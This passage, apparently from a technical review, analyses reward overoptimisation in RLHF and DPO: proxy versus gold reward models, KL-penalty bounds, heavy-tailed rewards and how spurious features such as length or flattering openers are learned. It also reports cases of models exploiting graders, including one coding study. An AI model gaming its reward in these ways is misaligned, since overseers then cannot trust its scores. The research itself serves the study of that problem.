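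Since DPO is known to lengthen responses, Rafailov and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction for length in its objective. The win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, and the decline may have been steeper. At small KL, the corrected model did worse than the standard one. Length was therefore only one of the things the models were exploiting.

This can happen even though training never uses a reward model to score new responses. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the loss, which many different policies can minimise. Suppose one label prefers response A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. If A and B are equally likely under the reference policy, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever they remain equally likely, whether each keeps half of the probability or nearly all of it moves to C. Real datasets compare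 only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so many policies fit them equally well. This may also be why the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons had little or no relation to the win rate under DPO and SLiC.

### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues approach this as a selection problem. In their model there is a large collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. (This σ is unrelated to the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model.) Each prompt makes some of the responses relevant, and p is the probability that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. A larger p means that comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for others. The reference policy chooses among relevant responses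 without regard to reward. A second policy sees the results of M comparisons and may spend a KL budget of K. Its average gain in true reward over the reference policy is at most

σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

One limit in the proof comes from the budget and another from the data. The budget limits how much probability a policy can move towards high-reward responses. The gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, by a standard inequality. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

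The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which 2pM, on average, are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the best of the relevant compared responses, or an unknown one if they are all worse than average. The expected maximum of m normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ is at most σ√(2 log m), and a similar calculation limits the gain here to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply, so the smaller one determines the bound.

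The two terms are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM), and any budget beyond that is useless. Doubling M raises this value by at most log 2, or about 0.7 nats, which for best-of-n corresponds to roughly doubling n. In an invented example where p is 1% and M is 100,000 comparisons, the largest useful budget is 7.6 nats and the gain is at most 3.90σ. With 200,000 comparisons, these figures rise to 8.3 nats and 4.07σ, which raises the limit on the gain by about 4%.

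Aouad and colleagues also construct a case in which the optimised policy comes close to the bound, with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). The two results come within a factor of √2 of each other as K and p√(2M) grow, but they can be far apart at smaller values. In the example, log(p√(2M)) is 1.5 nats, while log(1 + 2pM) is 7.6. Since p is a stylised quantity that nobody has measured for a real dataset, the theory predicts how the gain grows with data better than it predicts a safe budget in nats.

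In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of responses to 1,000 varied prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses from the reference policy for each of 128 new prompts, and optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting the responses using the exponential formula for π_β. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold gain at any strength of optimisation.

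A straight line in √(log M) described these peak gains well. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, it explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. It also explained 97.2% for the 4-billion-parameter proxy, and 95 to 96% for the two smaller proxies when random label noise reversed a third of the preferences. A line in log M did almost as well, explaining 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and did slightly better than √(log M) for that proxy with noisy labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape here because √(log M) only goes from about 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root. The figure of 0.7 nats per doubling rests on the theory, because the experiments measured the height of the peak and did not fit its position.

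Training proxies on more data also shrinks the share of the proxy gain that has no matching gold gain. With best-of-64, Wang and colleagues found that this share averaged 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 pairs and 17% for 80,000 pairs.

### Why the bound is flat where the measured curves fall

As K increases with M fixed, Aouad and colleagues' bound rises and then stays level, whereas Gao and colleagues' gold scores decline. These results are consistent because the bound applies to the best policy that anyone could build from the data, and that policy need not use its whole budget. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of continuing to optimise a policy against one particular proxy, which can reduce its true quality well below what the data would allow.

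The difference comes from how the proxy treats responses when the data provide little information about them. In Aouad and colleagues' construction, the proxy gives each response its expected true reward given all the comparisons. A response that nobody compared gets an average score. With this proxy, the average proxy reward of any policy built from the data equals its average true reward, so a larger budget cannot make the optimised policy worse.

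A reward model fitted in the usual way has no such guarantee. If each response has its own freely adjustable score, and one response wins the only comparison it appears in, the standard loss keeps falling as that response's score rises, so the score can grow without limit. One win is weak evidence of quality, yet strong optimisation would favour that response above almost everything else. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) analyses this setting of separate scores and derives exact expressions for KL and true reward as the penalty weakens. With unlimited data, the fitted scores converge to the true ones. With limited data, the two can differ in ways that make the true reward rise and then fall.

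Aouad and colleagues used ordinary fitted proxies, which can produce such a decline, but avoided it by using the gold score to choose the best n for each proxy. A developer without a gold model would have to find the peak some other way, so the reported gains are what the data make possible with ideal stopping.

### A gold reward model is not a human

All of these experiments use a language model to judge true quality. Gao and colleagues recognised that their results might not carry over to human preferences, because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long or confident answers, both scores rise when the policy produces more of them, and this counts as an improvement. The measured gap between proxy and gold then understates how far the proxy has diverged from true quality. The risk is greatest when the models are closely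 related. Gao and colleagues' gold model and proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture, while Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family.

The gold model also makes mistakes. In the riddle about something full of holes, it scored the pothole answer (0.55) above the sponge (0.48), so moving from the right answer to a wrong one counted as an improvement. It could also underrate responses that people would like, and this could explain part of a measured decline.

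Raychev and colleagues report these limits openly. Their gold model, trained on Reddit votes on stories, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. All the proxies were trained on its labels and came from the same Qwen3 family. In one setting, 94% of a policy's stories opened with the same line at the point where its gold score peaked, so the high score did not reflect the loss of variety. In seven of eight settings, the gold model also rated policies higher when their judges had answered directly instead of reasoning first. A different judge, also from Qwen3, preferred those policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage.

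Wang and colleagues did more to check their gold reward. They averaged two 8-billion-parameter reward models built on different language models, and had judges from an unrelated family compare pairs of responses. The two gold models agreed on 91% of pairs, and the judges agreed with the averaged gold reward on about 86%. The gold models came from the same series of reward models, so some of their agreement may reflect shared preferences. The judges are also language models and could share some of the same errors.

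*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes another check, in which developers split a set of human-labelled comparisons in half and train a separate reward model on each half. They then optimise the policy against one model and track its score from the other. A widening gap between the two scores shows that the policy is exploiting quirks of the first model. The check misses any error that both models learned, which can happen because the two halves have the same labellers and the same kinds of responses.

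## What a KL penalty limits and what it lets through

Developers add a KL penalty to keep the policy's outputs within the range where the reward model is accurate, but a policy trained with the penalty can still learn unintended behaviour.

1. The proxy gives some credit for a spurious feature, such as a confident tone, perhaps because labellers liked it or because it tended to accompany good answers in the comparison data.
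2. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so it favours whatever raises the score, tone included.
3. The penalty depends on how far the response probabilities have moved, whether or not the move improved the responses.
4. As β falls, the policy therefore moves further towards the spurious feature as well as towards quality.

The claims about the optimal policy and the penalty follow from the formula for π_β and the definition of KL divergence. The conclusion needs a qualification, because a feature's movement also depends on its covariance with the other features. A small model with normally distributed features makes this precise.

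### A Gaussian model of amplification

Suppose that each response to a prompt has a vector of features z, such as quality and style. Under the reference policy, z is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The proxy is a weighted sum of the features, r = wᵀz. Under π_β, the density of z is then proportional to

exp(−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + wᵀz/β).

Completing the square shows that this is again a normal distribution, with the same covariance Σ and a new mean

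m = Σw/β.

The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same covariance is ½ mᵀΣ⁻¹m, which here equals wᵀΣw/(2β²). The average proxy reward rises by wᵀΣw/β. Halving β therefore doubles the shift in every feature, doubles the proxy gain and quadruples the KL.

In an invented example, quality and style are independent with variance 1, so Σ is the identity matrix. The proxy has weights w = (1, 0.5), and the true reward is quality − 0.5·style², so harm grows with the square of the departure from the usual style.

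| 1/β | Shift in quality | Shift in style | Proxy gain | True gain | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

Because the variance of style stays the same, the average of style² rises by exactly the square of the shift in style. Writing t for 1/β, the true gain is t − t²/8, which peaks at t = 4 and returns to zero at t = 8. In terms of d, the square root of the KL, the gain is 1.265d − 0.2d². This is the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, with a = 1.265 and b = 0.2, and the gain disappears at four times the KL of the peak, as in their law. The match is weak evidence about real reward models, since any true reward that is linear in one feature and quadratic in another produces the same shape. The example does show that a single mildly overvalued feature can produce the rise and fall.

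Quality moves twice as far as style at every β, and style accounts for a fifth of the KL. At 10 nats, the trained policy gains 2 in true reward. A policy that moved only quality would gain 4.47, and one that moved only style would lose 10. The KL penalty is the same for all three, so only the proxy determines which one training favours. The model also offers a simple explanation for Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty affected the gold score like early stopping, because changing β selects a different point on the same path.

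The KL from shifting a feature does depend on how widely that feature varies in the reference policy's responses. Shifting any independent feature by one of its own standard deviations adds half a nat of KL, so a shift of a given size adds less KL when the feature varies more. If style had variance 4 in the illustration, it would shift by 2/β, twice as far as quality, even though its weight in the proxy is half as large.

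### Features that move without any weight in the proxy

Now suppose quality and style have a correlation of 0.5 under the reference policy, and the proxy leaves out style, so that w = (1, 0). The mean still moves by (1, 0.5)/β. Better answers tend to be more stylised, so a policy that favours them becomes more stylised too. The true gains at 1/β = 1, 4 and 8 are again 0.875, 2 and 0, at a somewhat lower KL of 0.5, 8 and 32 nats.

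| Correlation of quality and style | Weight on quality | Weight on style | Shift in quality × β | Shift in style × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

If style and quality have a correlation of 0.5, style remains unchanged only when the proxy penalises it at half the weight it gives to quality. If the correlation is −0.5, style can remain unchanged even though the proxy rewards it. A positive weight on a spurious feature is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for that feature to grow.

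The covariance between a property f and the proxy reward r determines whether weakening the KL penalty increases the average of f, and this holds without assuming normality. The average of f under the optimised policy π_β is its average under the reference policy with each response weighted by exp(r/β)/Z. The derivative of this average with respect to 1/β is the average of f·r minus the product of the averages of f and r, which is the covariance of f and r under π_β. As β falls, the average of f therefore rises for as long as f has positive covariance with r among the responses that the optimised policy currently produces.

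*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) applies this identity to the true reward. The true reward therefore rises exactly when it correlates positively with the proxy over the optimised policy's responses. In the first illustration the covariance is 1 − 1/(4β), which is zero where the true reward peaks. The correlation under the reference policy determines only the first part of the curve. At small distances the true gain is approximately √2·ρ·σ_J·d, where ρ is that correlation and σ_J is the standard deviation of the true reward. The illustration has ρ = 0.73 and σ_J = 1.22, which gives the slope of 1.265 found above.

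Bakshi and Bose tested these predictions on simulated robots. Their planner samples variations on a plan from a policy cloned from demonstrations, scores each with a reward model learned from comparisons, and executes an average weighted by the exponential of the score. The weights solve the same KL-regularised problem as π_β. The predicted initial slope came within 6% of the measured one in eleven of thirteen settings. Within each task, the true return roughly followed a·d − b·d², but the constants varied widely. Two walking robots improved and then got worse, while a robot arm got worse from the start on two tasks and improved throughout on a third. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict these outcomes. A reward model for opening a drawer ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true return over the planner's proposals.

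### The price of a verbal habit

KL is also a poor guide to how much a reader would notice or value a change. Suppose 5% of the reference policy's answers open with "Great question!", and a new policy opens every answer this way, then continues as the reference policy would after that phrase. Its KL from the reference policy is log(1/0.05) ≈ 3 nats, however little the phrase adds to quality and however long the rest of the answer is. Best-of-54 sampling also has a KL of about 3 nats, but with an accurate score and normally distributed quality, it would raise average quality by about 2.3 standard deviations.

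A very small bonus is enough to make the habit nearly universal. If the proxy adds a bonus b to answers with the phrase, and the phrase doesn't otherwise affect the score, the odds of the phrase under π_β increase by a factor of exp(b/β). Going from 5% to 99% takes a bonus of about 7.5β, which is less than 0.04 points at β = 0.005, the value in most of Wang and colleagues' runs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.04 means that a labeller would prefer the answer with the phrase 51% of the time. An error this small would be very hard to find in a test of the reward model's accuracy. The calculation describes the exact optimum, which a short training run may not reach, but it shows how weakly the penalty can defend against small, consistent errors.

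### A bound on harm as well as gain

Defenders of KL regularisation can reply that limiting how far a policy moves, regardless of direction, also limits how far it moves in harmful directions, even if nobody knows which directions those are. This can be proved when rewards do not have extreme tails.

Measure the true reward R from its average under the reference policy. R is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

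log E_ref[exp(λR)] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, positive or negative,

where E_ref is the average under the reference policy. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, and any reward confined between 0 and 1 satisfies it with σ = ½.

The derivation of π_β showed that no policy's penalised objective exceeds β log Z(x). Putting R in place of the proxy and λ in place of 1/β, we find that a policy π with KL divergence K satisfies

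E_π[R] ≤ K/λ + (1/λ) log E_ref[exp(λR)] ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2.

The right-hand side is the expression behind the budget limit in Aouad and colleagues' bound, and its smallest value is again σ√(2K). The same steps with −R in place of R limit the fall, so

|J(π) − J(π_ref)| ≤ σ√(2K).

The proxy does not appear in this inequality, so however badly the reward model errs, a policy within K nats of the reference policy can be at most σ√(2K) worse than the reference. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the upper bound for any policy under a KL constraint, including best-of-n, and uses it to explain why proxy rewards in earlier experiments grew roughly with the square root of KL. He points out that the limit comes from the tails of the reward under the reference policy, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it. *Best-of-N through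 the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a limit of the same order for the true reward under best-of-n and a smoothed variant of it.

The bound is most useful as a safety guarantee when the KL is small. To ensure that the true reward falls by no more than half a standard deviation, a developer has to keep the KL below 0.125 nats, which also limits any rise to half a standard deviation. At 10 nats, about where Gao and colleagues' longest best-of-n runs ended, the bound allows a fall of 4.5 standard deviations.

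A fixed β gives an even looser guarantee. The optimal policy scores at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy, so its proxy gain is at least βK. If the proxy is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_r, the gain is also at most σ_r√(2K), so K ≤ 2σ_r²/β². For σ_r = 1 and β = 0.1, K can be as high as 200 nats, and the true reward could then fall by 20 standard deviations. A developer who relies on the bound therefore has to measure the KL that a run reaches.

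The sub-Gaussian condition also excludes some ordinary rewards. In the Gaussian illustration, the style² term makes very bad responses more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Moving style alone lowers the true reward by one point per nat, or 10 points at 10 nats. The square-root formula, with the true reward's standard deviation of 1.22 in place of σ, gives a maximum fall of only 5.5 points at 10 nats.

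### When rare responses have enormous scores

The KL penalty gives no protection when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than exp(−ct) for every positive c. Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is then infinite for every β, so the formula for π_β no longer defines a policy and the penalised objective has no maximum.

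Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a small KL does not limit even the average proxy reward if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. In that case, for any target M and any positive ε, there is a policy with an average proxy reward above M and a KL below ε. They prove this first for distributions of a single number, then extend it to language models, using the facts that each generated token is simply appended to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

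The construction takes the responses that score above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, keeping their relative proportions. Because these responses all score more than t, the mean score rises by at least about c. The KL is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. If the score distribution has a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t increases.

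Suppose the proxy exceeds t with probability t⁻² for every t ≥ 1. Its average is then 2, and the average among responses that score above t is 2t. Only one response in 10¹² scores above a million. Suppose a new policy gives such a response once in every 100,000 answers and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The average proxy reward rises by about 10⁻⁵ × 2,000,000 = 20, while the KL is about 10⁻⁵ × (log 10⁷ − 1), or 0.00015 nats. At that KL, the average of a normally distributed proxy could rise by no more than 0.017 standard deviations. If the threshold is instead 10⁸ and one answer in ten million exceeds it, the gain is still 20 but the KL is only 0.000002 nats. Both policies make some responses at least ten million times more likely, but the KL stays tiny because it averages the logarithm of this factor over all the policy's answers, and almost none of them are such responses.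 Someone who read 1,000 answers from the first policy would have only a 1% chance of seeing one.

The effect on the true reward depends on its own tail. Kwa and colleagues show that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the KL is close to zero, so the policy gets an enormous score but is no better than before. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" refers to the loss of all benefit from optimisation, and the theorem does not require the policy to become worse. However, applying the same construction to the true reward with its sign reversed shows that a small KL does not rule out severe harm if very rare responses are disastrous enough.

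Training may not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the KL would more likely both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow too. Best-of-n with moderate n cannot produce such a policy, because it never multiplies a response's probability by more than n. Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. A judge whose verdicts map to numbers between 0 and 1, like the one Reflection uses, cannot cause this failure, though it can still reward the wrong feature.

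In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cover the range between the two extremes. They consider rewards whose tail probability falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, where θ = 2 corresponds to sub-Gaussian rewards and θ < 1 to heavy-tailed ones. The expected maximum of n draws then grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ). Since the KL of best-of-n grows like log n, the proxy gain from best-of-n can grow as fast as the square root of KL when θ = 2, and as fast as the square of KL when θ = ½. Zhang and colleagues also prove that other divergences can restore a finite limit in the heavy-tailed case.

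### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging theorem about a proxy V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average true reward under the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. When all the averages involved are finite, this follows because exp((V + X)/β) splits into a factor that depends only on V and one that depends only on X. Since V and X are independent, the policy shifts the distribution of V exactly as it would without error, so the error increases the KL without reducing the true reward.

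The result for light-tailed error depends on the error being independent of the true reward, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate. The Gaussian illustration violates it too. Its error is 0.5·style + 0.5·style², which is light-tailed, as is the true reward. But style affects both, so the responses with the largest errors are also among the worst. As β goes to zero, the true reward falls without limit despite the light tails.

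It is also not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward V has a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average of V tends to zero as the proxy score grows, but a direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because responses with V near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score. With either limit, the average true reward stops growing as the proxy score continues to rise.

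To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the written texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret because one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

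They then used a gradient-guided search for token sequences that would maximise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. But it was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The heavy-tailed construction, by contrast, obtains a huge score with almost no KL divergence.

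The evidence favours light tails for these two models, but a sample of 16,000 texts provides little information about responses with a probability of one in 10¹², and the search covered only a small part of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues add that light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. If the tails are light, their first theorem does not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, and they attribute it instead to dependence between error and true reward. Kwa and colleagues do not rule out that Gao and colleagues' reward models might have had heavier tails than these two.

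### KL penalties in recent training runs

The theory allows for a KL penalty to help, and in some experiments it clearly does. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a tuned KL penalty raised the win rate of a 3B-parameter policy from 26.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 52.8%. For a 0.5B-parameter policy, the win rate rose only from 12.8% to 16.9%. Training without regularisation brought only modest improvements in most cases. The rewards came from learned reward models, so these runs are close to the setting of the theory. Replacing the KL penalty with a gradient penalty worked better still, which suggests that a KL penalty solves only part of the problem.

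Experiments in image generation show the penalty's drawbacks clearly. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on two rule-based proxies. One measures whether the image contains the requested text, and the other, GenEval, checks properties such as the number and position of objects. The paper assessed quality with reward models whose scores the training did not optimise, including HPSv3, which predicts human preferences between images. It also measured the diversity of images generated for the same prompt. The starting model scored 0.58 on text, 0.63 on GenEval, 9.70 on HPSv3 and 21.84 on diversity.

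| Proxy | Regularisation | Proxy score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | none | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text | KL, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval | none | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval | KL, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, both proxy scores rose and image quality fell below that of the starting model. With β = 0.01, quality stayed about the same or improved slightly, but the models gained only 82% as much in text score and 58% as much in GenEval. The comparisons use equal numbers of training steps, 600 for text and 2,000 for GenEval, so the penalised models may have preserved quality by changing less from the starting model.

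In a counting task, the KL penalty held back useful learning. He et al. trained models to draw between one and nine objects. After 2,000 steps, accuracy on the trained task was 77% without a penalty, 56% at β = 0.01 and 41% at β = 0.04. When prompted for ten objects, which training had not covered, the model with β = 0.04 drew the right number 9% of the time, compared with 28% for the model trained without a penalty.

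GARDO, He and colleagues' method, applies the KL penalty only to images that the proxy ranks much higher than two other reward models do, which is about 10% of each batch. The other reward models help identify which departures from the reference model are suspect, which KL alone cannot do. GARDO also resets the reference model periodically and favours good images that differ from others in the same group. The combination kept the full gain on both proxies and most of the quality, although after GenEval training the trained model's HPSv3 score was below the starting model's. HPSv3 is a fairer test than two of the other quality measures He and colleagues report, because those two are the same reward models that select images for the penalty.

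*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a language model trained on coding tasks. Without regularisation, the model exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases under the system prompt that matched training. A stronger KL penalty on the policy suppressed this but also removed most of the benefit of training, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. A variant that penalises outputs that the initial model's default persona would rarely produce reduced the hacking and kept the accuracy gains.

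In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that no tested value of β prevented a decline in accuracy while still allowing the model to learn. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems until its accuracy on AIME24, a held-out set of competition problems, began to decline. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint with different values of β, using that checkpoint as the reference policy. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline, while β = 1 stopped both the decline and learning. For comparison, they cite a value of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1. When they used the original base model as the reference policy, performance deteriorated rapidly.

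The reward in these runs was the correctness of the final answer, so the policy had no learned preference score to exploit. Training reward rose while accuracy on new problems fell, which resembles overfitting more than an error in a reward model. The experiment is still informative about KL because Huang and colleagues measured the divergence in both directions. The penalty uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the new policy's responses. As β increased, this divergence fell sharply, while KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's responses, fell much more slowly. The second divergence is large when the new policy rarely gives responses that the reference policy often gave. A policy can therefore keep the penalty small while discarding most of its former ways of solving a problem. One that keeps only a tenth of its original responses, in their original proportions, has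 a KL(π ‖ π_ref) of 2.3 nats, but its KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, ARMOR, acts directly on the discarded solutions. It adds a correct solution from the reference policy to each group of responses during training, and optimises a mixture of the current and reference policies instead of subtracting a KL penalty. With 200 further steps, accuracy on AIME24 rose from 37.1% to 43.0%. Accuracy on AMC, another set of competition problems, rose from 69.4% to 76.1%, which is better evidence because they chose checkpoints by their AIME24 scores. Adding the reference solutions alone prevented the decline, though accuracy levelled off lower. Changing only the objective raised the peak, but accuracy eventually collapsed.

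## How a learned objective comes to reward spurious features

The Gaussian model of amplification assumed a proxy that already rewarded style. A reward model learns to reward style by fitting comparison data, and this can happen even if style doesn't affect a response's quality.

### A definition by intervention

A feature of a response is spurious if changing it, while keeping the content fixed, would not change which response an informed reader prefers. An informed reader is someone who has understood both responses and checked their claims. Content means the facts, the reasoning and how well they answer the request. Because the definition depends on what happens when the feature is deliberately changed, a correlation in a dataset cannot settle whether a feature is spurious.

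Length can correlate with the quality of an answer without causing it. When a user asks for a proof, longer answers are often better because they include every step. But padding a finished proof does not improve it for an informed reader, so length is spurious for this prompt. Deleting a needed step would change both length and preference, but it would also change the content, so it does not test length alone. For other prompts, length itself can matter. If the user wants a summary of at most 50 words, padding it past the limit makes it worse even though the facts are the same.

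A spurious feature can still be good evidence. Someone who cannot follow the proof might reasonably guess that the longer version is more complete.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues use a similar definition in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026). They call features causal if they determine a response's true utility, and assume that human preferences stay the same when only spurious features change. But they also say that spurious features arise when annotators prefer longer or more formal responses of equal quality. These two statements are compatible only if the preferences in the definition can differ from the labels in the data, which is why the definition above refers to informed preference.

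### A linear theory of preference learning

Moya and colleagues analyse DPO for a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for each prompt. For each comparison, let Δφ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Let θ be the change in the weights from the reference policy. The DPO loss is then

−log σ(β θᵀΔφ),

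which is logistic regression on feature differences. With β = 1 and reference weights of zero, it is also the standard loss for a linear reward model, so the analysis covers both methods.

Each comparison pushes the weights in the direction Δφ, with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(βθᵀΔφ). When βθᵀΔφ is small, this strength is approximately ½ − βθᵀΔφ/4. At the optimum the pushes average to zero, which gives

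Σθ = (2/β) μ.

Here μ is the average of Δφ, and Σ is the average of ΔφΔφᵀ. Both describe differences between preferred and rejected responses, so this Σ is not the covariance matrix of the reference policy's responses in the Gaussian model. The implicit reward has weights βθ = 2Σ⁻¹μ, which do not depend on β. A smaller β makes the policy respond more strongly to the same learned reward.

A spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. **Mean bias** occurs when preferred responses have more of the feature on average, so its entry in μ is not zero. **Correlation leakage** occurs when differences in the feature correlate with differences in a causal feature, so the weight on one depends on the weight on the other. If either condition holds, then by the main theorem the optimum "generically" gives spurious features nonzero weight, even with unlimited data.

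### When the two channels cancel

Two features, quality and style, are enough to test the word "generically". Suppose each has an average squared difference of 1, and the average product of the two differences is ρ. Write μ_q and μ_s for the average differences in quality and style. The weight on style is then

θ_s = (2/β) · (μ_s − ρμ_q) / (1 − ρ²),

and exchanging μ_q and μ_s gives the weight on quality. In an invented example, ρ = 0.5, β = 1 and μ_q = 0.5.

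| Average style difference μ_s | Weight on quality | Weight on style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

These weights are too large for the small-margin approximation to be accurate, but dividing both averages by ten divides every weight by ten and does not change the pattern.

In the first row, only leakage operates, and it makes the weight on style negative. Better responses tend to be more stylish, so if the preferred responses are no more stylish than the rejected ones, plainer responses must have been preferred at a given quality. In the second row, mean bias contributes +0.67 and leakage −0.67, so they cancel.

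Moya and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that exact cancellation is possible, and a footnote defines "generically" as outside a measure-zero set of problem instances. The way people label responses links μ and Σ, so cancellation isn't the coincidence it would be if the two could take any values independently. Suppose labellers judge by quality alone, and the style difference between two responses is, on average, half the quality difference. If preferred responses are 0.5 better on average, they will also be 0.25 more stylish on average, which is exactly the value that gives style no weight.

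The cancellation also holds without the approximation. The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the labels. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and utility is a weighted sum of the causal features, the weights that generated the labels, which are zero for every spurious feature, also minimise the average loss over unlimited data. This is true however strongly quality and style are correlated, as long as they sometimes vary separately.

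The paper's theoretical set-up specifies ground-truth weights of this kind, so with Bradley–Terry labels it belongs to the measure-zero set that the theorem excludes. Moya and colleagues point out that their theory does not require Bradley–Terry labels and depends only on the statistics of feature differences. This is true of the algebra, but it does not explain why these statistics would fail to cancel in real data. The theorem would need a further condition to show that spurious weight arises even when labellers judge by true quality alone.

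### What prevents the cancellation

Biased labellers are the simplest such condition. In the third row of the table, preferred responses are 0.15 more stylish than their quality would predict, because labellers favoured style for its own sake. The weight of 0.40 correctly describes the labels, but the labels differ from informed preference. The labels in Moya and colleagues' main linear experiments depend on both spurious and causal features.

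A reward model with the wrong functional form can learn to reward spurious features even when the labels are unbiased. Suppose the strength of labellers' preferences grows more than proportionally with differences in quality, and so do differences in style. A reward that is linear in quality and style cannot match those preferences using quality alone, but it fits them better with some weight on style.

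Stopping training early can also leave weight on a spurious feature, even when the optimum has none. The first gradient step moves the weights in the direction of μ, so in the second row of the table it gives style half as much weight as quality. In the linearised equations, starting from zero weights, the weight on style rises to 0.19, when the weight on quality is 0.62, and then returns to zero as the weight on quality approaches 1.

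One simulation by Moya and colleagues fits this account. The labels depended only on causal features, which correlated with the spurious ones. Over 15,000 training steps, the spurious weights overshot the theoretical prediction and then drifted down, but ended above it. Moya and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to margins that had grown too large for the approximation to hold. Incomplete training could also have contributed.

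### Quality that the reward model sees imperfectly

The remaining condition is probably the hardest to avoid, because no reward model can measure quality exactly. It can arise even with unbiased labels, a well-chosen formula and long training.

In an invented example, quality q has variance 1. The reward model has only a noisy reading m = q + e, where the noise e is independent of everything else and also has variance 1. Style s has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with quality, but adds nothing to it. All the variables are normally distributed with mean zero. The best prediction of quality has the form a·m + b·s, with a and b chosen so that the prediction error is uncorrelated with both m and s. This gives two equations:

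2a + 0.5b = 1
0.5a + b = 0.5

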